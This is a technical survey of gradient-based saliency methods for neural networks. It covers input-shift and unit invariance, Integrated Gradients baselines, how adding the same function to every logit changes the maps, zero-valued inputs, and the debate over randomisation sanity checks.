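Kindermans and colleagues write that they use a convolutional network, but their next sentence describes a multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit takes the whole image as input and has its own bias. This slip affects how general the demonstrations are. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same bias at every position. A uniform shift changes the filter's sum by the same amount everywhere, so correcting that one bias cancels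 it, except near the edges if the layer pads the image with zeros that do not shift. A checkerboard or cat shift changes the sum by different amounts at different positions, and in general a single bias per filter can't cancel it. The cat demonstration therefore works as described on a perceptron, but an ordinary convolutional network would first need an extra layer of position-specific biases.

Kindermans and colleagues find that the gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet pass the test, but add that none of the three would be invariant between networks with *different* weights, even if those networks made identical predictions for every input. This is false for the raw gradient, which is implementation invariant, a property Sundararajan and colleagues trace to the chain rule. SmoothGrad applied to the raw gradient inherits this property, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated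 Gradients Attribution Method* counts SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

The remark can be true of Guided Backprop. For positive $x$, the networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ have the same output and the same gradient, 1. Guided Backprop also gives 1 for the first network, but it gives 2 for the second because it discards the negative signal passed back through the subtracted unit.

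Zhou and colleagues came closest to replicating the test, but they compared the two maps by rank correlation instead of by eye. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. For the raw gradient, they report 0.50 for a small perceptron on MNIST and 0.03 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Taken at face value, these results contradict the derivation, because exact bias correction makes the raw gradients identical, so the correlation should be 1.

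Zhou and colleagues most likely measured whether a map survives retraining, which is worth knowing but is not what the original test measured. They describe using offset data with the same model *architecture*, and they do not mention correcting the biases. If they trained a second network on the shifted images, it would have learned a somewhat different function, with different gradients. Two other details fit this explanation. They suggest that the low figure on CIFAR-10 may come from the network's poor accuracy of 59%, but accuracy has no effect on the test when the biases are corrected exactly. SmoothGrad's score on MNIST also rose with the amount of noise, from 0.52 at the lowest level to 0.59 at the highest, as one would expect if two separately trained networks agree more on broad features than on fine detail.

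Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, offers a version much closer to the original. It adds a constant to the data, −1 unless the user chooses otherwise, adjusts the model's bias to match, and returns "true" if the attributions have not changed. It supports only a single constant value for the shift, so it can't reproduce the checkerboard or the cat. Integrated Gradients with a lowest-pixel baseline would pass in this software and fail in the paper's harder tests. (The documentation also labels the metric a "completeness" test, which is a different property.)

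### Normalisation as a remedy

As a remedy, Kindermans and colleagues propose normalising the data before computing attributions, in a way that undoes the shift. For example, suppose we subtract from each pixel its average over the data set. Adding $m$ to every image also adds $m$ to the average, so the subtraction cancels the shift. The network then receives the same numbers under either encoding, and gradient times input gives the same scores.

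But the normalisation has to match the transformation. Subtracting a single average from every pixel would remove a uniform shift but not a checkerboard or cat pattern. Those patterns need a separate average for each pixel. Subtraction alone does not correct a change of scale. Kindermans and colleagues concede that the remedy is far from systematic and call for research into reference points that would be reliable without a new fix for each case.

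Even where normalisation works, it does not establish which scores were right. If both features in the two-feature example average 0.5, normalising changes the input (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and gradient times input gives the scores (1.5, 1). These differ from both earlier results, (3, 0) and (0, 2), because they measure contributions relative to an average case. People who normalise this way will get matching maps from the same model, but they still need a reason to compare a prediction with the average case rather than with another baseline.

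## Changes of unit and shifts of the logits

A measurement can be re-encoded by rescaling it as well as by adding a constant. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies it by 1.8 and then adds 32. Whether an explanation should stay the same after the conversion depends on what it measures. The effect of one more degree should change, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller, but the amount that the temperature contributed to the output should stay the same.

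### Affine scale invariance

Economists studied a similar problem in cost sharing, the theory of how to divide a joint cost among the people whose demands caused it. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, applied that theory to attribution. In their main example, a firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The task is to divide a change in spending among the changes in these three variables. In cost sharing, demands start from zero, which is the same quantity in every unit, so one well-known axiom requires only that the shares not depend on the units. The variables in an attribution problem can start anywhere, and some have no natural zero, so Sun and Sundararajan use a stronger axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires that the shares not depend on the choice of zero point either.

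Let $T$ replace feature $i$ by $c x_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, and leave the other features alone. To keep its predictions, the model must undo this change first, so $f$ becomes $\tilde f = f \circ T^{-1}$. A method $A$ with baseline $x'$ is affine scale invariant if

$$A(x, x', f) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, f \circ T^{-1}\big)$$

The baseline changes along with the input. By the chain rule, the new derivative is the old one divided by $c$:

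$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The raw gradient therefore depends on the unit but not on the zero point. Gradient times input becomes

$$(c x_i + d)\,\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{d}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which equals the old score if $d = 0$. Its dependence is the reverse: a new unit has no effect, but a new zero point does. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. That difference grows by a factor of $c$, every gradient on the path shrinks by the same factor, and $d$ drops out, so the score stays the same under both changes.

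A model that outputs 0.5 times the temperature in degrees Celsius returns 10 at 20 °C. The equivalent model for a temperature $t$ in degrees Fahrenheit must return $0.5\,(t - 32)/1.8$, which is about $0.278\,t - 8.9$. It also returns 10 at 68 °F, the same temperature.

| Score | 20 °C | 68 °F | 293.15 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 18.9 | 146.6 |
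| Integrated Gradients from the freezing point of water | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The baseline in the last row is the same temperature in all three units (0 °C, 32 °F or 273.15 K). Gradient times input instead compares the reading with the scale's zero. This is −17.8 °C on the Fahrenheit scale and absolute zero on the Kelvin scale, and absolute zero is not a useful baseline for explaining a weather model.

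Multiplying the gradient by each input's difference from a stated baseline is enough to make the scores independent of the units. In Sun and Sundararajan's example, spending is the product of an amount, a price and an exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient between the baseline and the final values, gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which do add up to 86.

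Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies affine scale invariance together with certain other requirements. One proof in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* covers methods that average gradients along a path on which no feature reverses direction. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units and zero points can move the baseline to all zeros and the input to all ones, so the path must have the same shape for every input. A symmetry condition, which requires interchangeable features with equal values to get equal scores, then forces the path to be a straight line.

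Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) claimed a uniqueness result for Integrated Gradients in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* found a gap in it. The claim relied on a theorem about costs that never fall as demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature increases. The later proofs add an axiom to close the gap.

### Tables with mixed units and normalised images

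Units matter most for tabular data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The coefficients, which are the raw gradient, were 399 for body mass index and 4.9 for blood pressure. These can be compared because scikit-learn, the library that supplies the data, has already centred every column on zero and scaled them all to the same spread. In ordinary units, the first would be in points per kg/m² and the second in points per millimetre of mercury, and ranking them would make no sense.

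The centring also gives gradient times input a sensible baseline. Zero now represents the average patient, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that the model's constant term, 154.15, closely matches the average outcome. The scores therefore measure how much each feature moves a patient's prediction away from about 154. With the original columns, they would measure contributions relative to a patient whose blood pressure is zero.

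If the data are not already standardised, multiplying each derivative by the feature's standard deviation corrects for units without requiring a baseline. The result is the effect of a typical change in the feature, as with standardised regression coefficients. It still measures sensitivity, and it depends on the data set used to compute the standard deviations.

All the pixels in a greyscale image share a unit, so changing the range from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every derivative by 255 and leaves the heatmap looking the same. Colour images usually go through per-channel normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The standard deviations commonly used for ImageNet are nearly equal (0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue), so the rescaling hardly affects how the channels compare in a raw-gradient map. The rescaling could matter much more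 for satellite images whose channels come from different instruments.

The subtraction has a larger effect on gradient times input. The usual ImageNet averages are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, so zero now represents a dull grey, and a black pixel has the values −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8. With this preprocessing, gradient times input measures contributions relative to a grey image, even if the reader of the map assumes the comparison is with black.

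### Whether the fault lies in the baseline

Affine scale invariance suggests a reply to Kindermans and colleagues. The shift in their test changed the meaning of zero from black to white, and a contribution relative to black should differ from one relative to white. On this view, gradient times input gave correct scores for two different baselines, and the fault was that nobody had stated the baseline. If the baseline is a chosen picture, encoded in the same way as the input, the scores are the same in both encodings.

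The reply also covers the checkerboard and the cat, where the lowest-pixel baseline failed because it was uniform. If the baseline is instead the shifted copy of a black image, $x' + m$, then

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$$

and the gradients along the path are unchanged too. The new baseline contains the same faint cat as the input, so the cat cancels.

This diagnosis is right, but it helps only people who know their baseline. Someone who downloads a network with its preprocessing built in may never learn what zero stands for. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion of images assumes the preprocessing is known.

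A user who knows the encoding still has to choose a baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists several alternatives, including averaging the results for a black and a white image, averaging over training images, and using blurred or random images. Some researchers object to plain black or white images because these images look nothing like the data. Affine scale invariance guarantees that a chosen baseline will give the same scores in every encoding, but it doesn't help the user choose one.

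### Adding the same function to every logit

The raw gradient needs no baseline, and a shift of the input leaves it unchanged. But the gradient of a logit can change when the logits shift, even though every prediction stays the same. Let $g$ be any function of the input, and add $g(x)$ to the logit of every class. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

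so no probability changes for any input. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has logits $S_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1$ and $S_{\text{dog}} = 3x_2$ and ignores $x_3$, a pixel in the corner. Adding $5x_3$ to both logits changes the gradient for "cat" from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 5). The corner pixel now has the highest score, although the predictions still don't depend on it.

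In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude from this construction that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". If $g = h - S_{\text{cat}}$, the cat logit becomes $h$, which can be any function. This controls the map for every image, whereas the cat drawing worked for one chosen digit. It can only do so for one class at a time, because the differences between the logits stay fixed. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fail in the same way when applied to logits, because each adds its own scores for $g$ to the map.

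The raw gradient is still implementation invariant if the function being explained is the logit. The two networks here compute different logits but the same probabilities, so the problem arises when someone uses a logit's gradient to explain a probability.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried the construction on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They drew maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. The logit maps highlighted the upper left corner whether the target class was a soccer ball, a dog or a "maze". The original network's map for "maze" had highlighted lines drawn on the grass. The maps based on probabilities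 did not change.

These are a few Grad-CAM illustrations, not maps of the raw input gradient, for which the evidence is the derivation. The sharp corner is a little surprising because standard Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, which should spread the effect of the added term across the map. Lerma and Lucas may have used a variant without the averaging.

They also suggest that the problem could arise by accident, because the training loss is the same with or without the added term. However, ordinary training limits this more than the construction might suggest. The derivative of the usual loss, cross-entropy, with respect to logit $k$ is $P_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero, so the gradient has no component that raises or lowers all the logits equally. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives the corresponding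 constraint on the last layer's weights, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, for each unit feeding the last layer, the sum of its weights to all the classes stays constant during training.

Under plain gradient descent, the weights behind the *average* logit keep their random starting values. These weights are averages over the classes, so with many classes they start out small, because independent random weights mostly cancel. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes them smaller still. (Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately, do not conserve these averages exactly.) In a network trained this way, a class's logit is roughly its lead over the average logit, and adding $g$ to all the logits cannot change that lead. So "meaningless" is probably too strong for many ordinary networks, but it is a fair warning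 about a model from an untrusted source.

### The implicit density hypothesis

If the loss allows logit gradients to be almost anything, it is puzzling that they resemble the objects in the images at all. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation treats the classifier as a model of the images themselves. Define a joint probability density for image $x$ and class $k$ as

$$p(x, k) = \frac{e^{S_k(x)}}{Z}$$

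where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total equal to one. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax. If all classes are equally common, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

because $Z$ does not depend on the image. On this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that the network treats as more typical of class $c$. Adding $g$ to the logits changes which images count as typical without changing how the network classifies any of them. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients look orderly when this implicit density is close to the real distribution of images.

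To test it, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was trained with a score-matching term, which pulls the gradient of the implicit log density towards that of the data. Another had a term meant to do the opposite, and a third had a simple penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient of a class's logit upwards. They scored the images with the GAN-test, which measures how often an independently trained classifier recognises the intended class.

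| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks gave the clearest maps, and the anti-score-matched network gave the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret also set the pixels with the lowest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The same two networks kept the most and the anti-score-matched one the least. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

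The experiments show that changing the training can make gradients clearer or noisier, but not that the density is the reason. The gradient penalty has no explicit density objective, yet it did better than score matching on the GAN-test, and score matching also penalises large gradients. The ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, which fits poorly with the idea that ordinary training brings the density close to the data.

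In another test, gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the ordinary network could do without. A map can therefore do well on this test by capturing the structure of the images, even if it contains nothing specific to the network under study. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend not using logit gradients for interpretation, or else using them only on networks trained in one of these two ways. They leave open why ordinary training would align the density with the data.

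Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, replaced the density explanation with one about robustness. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A model is robust off the manifold if noise pointing away from this surface changes its output much less than noise in general. For small noise $u$ the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, so comparing the average squared changes gives

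$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f \cdot u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f \cdot u)^2} = \frac{\lVert \nabla f_{\text{off}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}$$

where "off" marks the part that points away from the surface. A model is therefore robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold.

They also argue that the relevant surface is a "signal manifold" made up of only the informative parts of images, rather than whole images. The best possible classifier has no reason to respond to a background that carries no information about the class, and they prove that its gradients lie on this manifold. A gradient can then resemble the object even if the network does not model complete images. In their experiments, off-manifold robustness correlated well with how closely a model's gradients resembled those of a generative image model. They propose,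 but do not prove, that gradients look meaningful to people only when they lie on the signal manifold. Their classifiers output probabilities, from which $g$ has already cancelled, so the result about the best classifier doesn't explain why *logit* gradients are orderly.

### Outputs that survive the shift

Differentiating the log-probability instead of the logit removes the dependence on $g$:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

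Adding the same function $g$ to every logit doesn't change the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla z_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla z_k$, where $z_k$ are the logits, because $\nabla g$ appears in both terms and cancels. The gradient of the probability is this vector multiplied by $P_c$, so for a single image the two raw-gradient heatmaps are identical after rescaling. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally recommend the probability, mainly because the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to determine how each feature affects the loss, whereas the same calculation with logits requires the gradients of all the classes. They make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the probability is close to its limit.

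One can also differentiate the difference between two logits, which shows what favours one class over the other. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) extends this to many classes by subtracting the average of the other logits, or a smooth version of their maximum. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that a probability-based Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of such differences. Taking differences can remove regions that raise the logits of two classes at once, such as a second animal in the picture.

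Researchers have not settled whether to compute saliency from the logits or the softmax output. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method that starts from the softmax output and found that it gave more relevant explanations of why the network chose one class over others. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that gradient-based methods located the relevant region better with logits. Both findings can be true, because the part shared by all the logits may be too small in a normally trained network to spoil the map.

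The probability's gradient is guaranteed to be the same only when the probabilities match exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss can change its gradient greatly. For one feature, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative by as much as 10.

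## Zero-valued inputs and the effect of multiplying by the input

Even with a fixed network and encoding, gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, whatever the network does with it, because one factor of the product $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ is zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, multiplying by the image prevents the map from highlighting the ball.

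### A detector of dark pixels

One pixel is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let

$$f(x) = 1 - x$$

This detector outputs 1 for a black pixel ($x = 0$) and 0 for a white one. The derivative at $x = 0$ is −1, so gradient times input gives the only feature a score of $0 \cdot (-1) = 0$, even though the output is at its maximum.

Inverting the image gives $y = 1 - x$, so black has the value 1. The equivalent detector is $\tilde f(y) = y$, and the same black pixel gets a score of 1.

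| For the same black pixel | Black is 0 | Black is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Raw gradient | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |

The raw gradient correctly changes sign, because brightening the pixel now lowers its encoded value. Its size is 1 either way, so a map of absolute values stays the same. A raw gradient can also be zero, but only if the output is locally flat in that feature, not merely because the feature's value is zero.

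The map is blank here because the detector's response comes entirely from its bias. The output is $-x$, which is 0, plus the constant 1, and gradient times input doesn't assign the constant to any pixel. For a white pixel, the output is 0 but the score is −1, so the map is not blank even though the detector doesn't respond.

### Where zeros occur in real data

About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. If black is encoded as 0, gradient times input is zero at all of these pixels for any network. They include the empty middle of the digit 0, which helps to distinguish it from an 8. Ancona and colleagues encoded the background as −1 instead, and on one of their networks Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the middle of a 0. With black encoded as 0 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients would have given those pixels a score of zero.

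In photographs normalised by the usual ImageNet averages, zero is a dull grey, so multiplying by the input shrinks the scores of pixels near that colour almost to zero. The scores don't reach zero because brightness comes in whole numbers, none of which equals the average exactly. A red value of 124 out of 255 becomes 0.0056 after normalisation, and a red value of 0 becomes −2.12. If the derivative is the same for both, the second gets a score about 380 times as large in magnitude.

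DNA models usually encode each position as four numbers, one each for the bases A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the other three. Gradient times input can then score only the base that is present. Take a model that outputs 1 unless a position holds a G:

$$f = 1 - x_G$$

At a position with an A, the output is 1 and all four scores are zero. But because the four inputs always add up to 1, the formula $x_A + x_C + x_T$ matches the first formula's output on every possible sequence, and it gives the A a score of 1. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two formulas, so training could produce either.

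This ambiguity also affects the raw gradient, which is (0, 0, −1, 0) for $1 - x_G$ and (1, 1, 0, 1) for $x_A + x_C + x_T$. However, the differences between entries are the same for both formulas. In each case, the derivative for G is 1 lower than the derivative for A, and the output would fall by the same amount if a mutation replaced the A with a G.

Yes-or-no columns in a table are a simpler case. Suppose a hospital's model adds 2 to the risk score of every unvaccinated patient, so that $f = 2(1 - v)$. An unvaccinated patient has $v = 0$, so gradient-times-input gives the column an attribution of 0. If the hospital had recorded "unvaccinated" instead of "vaccinated", the attribution would be 2.

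Text is different because networks represent each word as a vector, its embedding, and a zero in one component has no particular meaning. To get one number per word, Ancona and colleagues added up the scores of the components, of which their model of film reviews had 32. The word's score is then the dot product of its embedding $e$ and the gradient:

$$\sum_k e_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_k} = e \cdot \nabla_e f$$

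A dot product is zero whenever the two vectors are perpendicular, even if both are long. With the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −2), the components score 2 and −2, so the word scores 0 even though the output is sensitive to both components. A word absent from the text has no position in the map, so if a review seems lukewarm because it never uses the word "great", no score can show that.

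### Features that equal their baseline

Integrated Gradients has the same problem at the baseline value rather than at zero. Its score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero for every network. The dark pixel scores 0 with a black baseline and $(0 - 1)(-1) = 1$ with a white one. Averaging over the two baselines gives the dark pixel ½, but it gives a mid-grey pixel 0, because that pixel scores −½ with the black baseline and ½ with the white one. In a linear model, averaging scores over baselines is the same as using the average baseline, which here is mid-grey.

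Occlusion has the same problem, since replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. Ancona and colleagues consider the problem inherent, because a feature can happen to have whatever value is chosen as the baseline. They mention a method that instead averages over plausible values for the missing pixels, but describe it as extremely slow, limited to images and only marginally better.

They defend the usual choice of zero as "reasonable, although arbitrary" because an all-zero input often gives an output near zero for every class. The dark-pixel detector is an exception because an all-zero input gives its highest possible output.

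A score of zero can still be correct, because a term equal to zero contributes nothing to a sum, whatever its weight. Smilkov and colleagues similarly defend multiplying by the image as a way to measure each pixel's contribution to the total score. In the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, an investor who puts nothing into the fund that grows tenfold gets nothing from it, so a score of 0 accurately describes that fund's contribution to the final capital. But the score is a poor answer to the question of why the final capital is so small, since the reason is that the investor put nothing into that fund.

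Similarly, the dark pixel adds nothing to the detector's output relative to black. But someone who asks why the detector responded presumably wants a comparison with white pixels, which leave it unresponsive.

### The picture inside the map

Multiplying by the input also copies the photograph into the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. For example, if the gradient were 0.3 at every pixel, the map would be a dimmed copy of the photograph. They published their maps with and without the multiplication.

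A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two networks have completely unrelated gradients $u$ and $v$ at the same image, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The signed products $x_i u_i$ and $x_i v_i$ are uncorrelated. Their absolute values are correlated, however, because they share the factor $|x_i|$. If $m$ is the average size of a gradient entry and $s^2$ its average square, the correlation across pixels is

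$$r = \frac{m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(|x|)}{s^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] - m^2\,\mathbb{E}[|x|]^2}$$

For a normal distribution, $m^2/s^2 = 2/\pi$, so an image with 20% white pixels and 80% black pixels gives a correlation of 0.58 even though the networks are unrelated.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied the same image by each of two random vectors and compared the products. They concluded that the structure of the input dominates the gradient, especially for inputs with many zeros.

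### The randomisation tests

This experiment followed up on the paper's two main tests, which check whether a saliency map depends on anything the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues worried that people judge maps by how they look. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a convincing outline of the object without using any model.

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps for the same image. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, starting at the output layer, and another randomises one layer at a time. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.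 If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

For ImageNet, they used Inception v3, whose top five guesses include the right class for 93.9% of test images, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a perceptron, each on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. On MNIST, the two networks reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy respectively. They compared the saliency maps by eye and by rank correlation, both with and without taking absolute values first. For ImageNet, they added two measures of visual similarity.

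The raw gradient changed substantially in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues say it passes. Guided Backprop fails. Gradient times input is in neither group because its result depended on the measure. In the weight test, a small bird was still recognisable in its map after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this resemblance. Without absolute values, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception v3, the signed correlations for gradient times input coincided with those for the raw gradient.

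The label test gave similar results. Many scores changed sign, but the digit's shape remained prominent. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

A linear model shows why the two scores differ. With random weights, the raw gradient is white noise, while gradient times input is a noisy version of the image. The signs still depend on the weights, because multiplying two gradient maps by the same nonzero pixel value doesn't change whether their signs agree.

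The raw gradient can contain traces of the picture too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyses a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative for each pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area the nearby units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge some of them switch, and the derivative changes. The raw gradient therefore shows edges even if the filter is random. This isn't necessarily an error. One anonymous reviewer of the paper objected that a single convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector, so a correct explanation of it might well show edges (NIPS, 2018).

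### Signs and shared zeros

The signed correlations matter because of a dispute over an earlier version of the work. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the same group claimed that random networks give maps similar to those of trained ones, both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three designers of Integrated Gradients, replied in a short paper whose title puts *A Note about* before the original title. They examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Their argument also applies to gradient times input, which is zero at the same pixels when black is 0, and the curves of the two methods coincide on the MNIST perceptron.

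Their main point was about the black pixels. These get a score of zero from both the trained and the random network, so the two maps agree on most of the image before the comparison starts. If a share $q$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is about

$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1 - q)^2}$$

With half the pixels at zero this is 0.86, consistent with the correlation above 0.8 in Sundararajan and Taly's simulation. With 80% at zero, as in MNIST, it is 0.98. One would therefore expect any two networks to produce the near-perfect correlation in the workshop paper.

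When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to multiplying by the image. Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same digit, gave an average correlation of 0.424 on the nonzero pixels. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

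So the scores depend on the weights. But an absolute-value heatmap hides the scores' signs, so the original warning still applies to anyone viewing one. Sundararajan and Taly attribute the problem to the display and recommend separate colours for positive and negative scores, but they agree that researchers need to learn more about how people read these maps. The workshop paper now includes a note that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses Sundararajan and Taly's concerns.

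The reviewer who defended the edges also argued that the real fault of gradient times input is the special role it gives to zero. That role makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no stroke, but not for photographs. The persistence of the picture would then be a side effect of how the method treats zero. The 0.424 figure counts against this explanation because it comes only from nonzero pixels. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) attributes the persistence to the multiplication itself, since the input is a factor that doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

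*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) tries to fix gradient times input. It computes a map for every possible label and uses a competition among them to remove the less relevant pixels from the map. This is sensible because a pixel's value is the same in every label's map, so comparing labels mostly compares gradients. The method can't restore a zero-valued pixel, because such a pixel scores zero for every label.

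### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Later criticism of the tests also affects how much credit the raw gradient deserves for passing them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so a map from a random network and a correct map from a trained one may both highlight it. We would then learn nothing about the saliency method from their similarity.

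They built tasks in which a correct saliency map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another group, and only the first photograph determined the label. An 18-layer network reached about 77% accuracy on this task. In the examples they show, maps from the trained network highlight only the relevant photograph, while maps from a random network highlight both. The raw gradient showed this difference, and so did Guided Backprop, which had failed the original tests.

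Yona and Greenfeld go a little far in concluding that the tests give no reason to prefer the raw gradient to Guided Backprop. Their examples show that Guided Backprop can respond to training on some tasks, but its maps still barely change for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They did not test gradient times input, which would remove the irrelevant photograph from the map only if the gradient at the photograph's pixels were close to zero.

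Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that noisy maps score well on these tests. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares two images patch by patch and includes a factor that depends on the covariance between the patches. They prove that if this covariance can't be negative, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a map of pure random noise gets nearly the best possible score. Raw gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, and gradient times input inherits the noise, so a low similarity after randomisation may come partly from noise that was there before randomisation.

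They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same if only the top layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing above them can respond to it either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups of units are the same size and every activation in one is at least five times every activation in the other, then by their theorem the chance that random weights make the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%. In a 34-layer network with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so an accurate map had to stay similar.

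Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model does. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard the raw gradient passes, but a larger change in its map doesn't make it better than another method.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to correct the tests. One revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, which supports the complaint about noise. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this noise explains only a small part of the gap.

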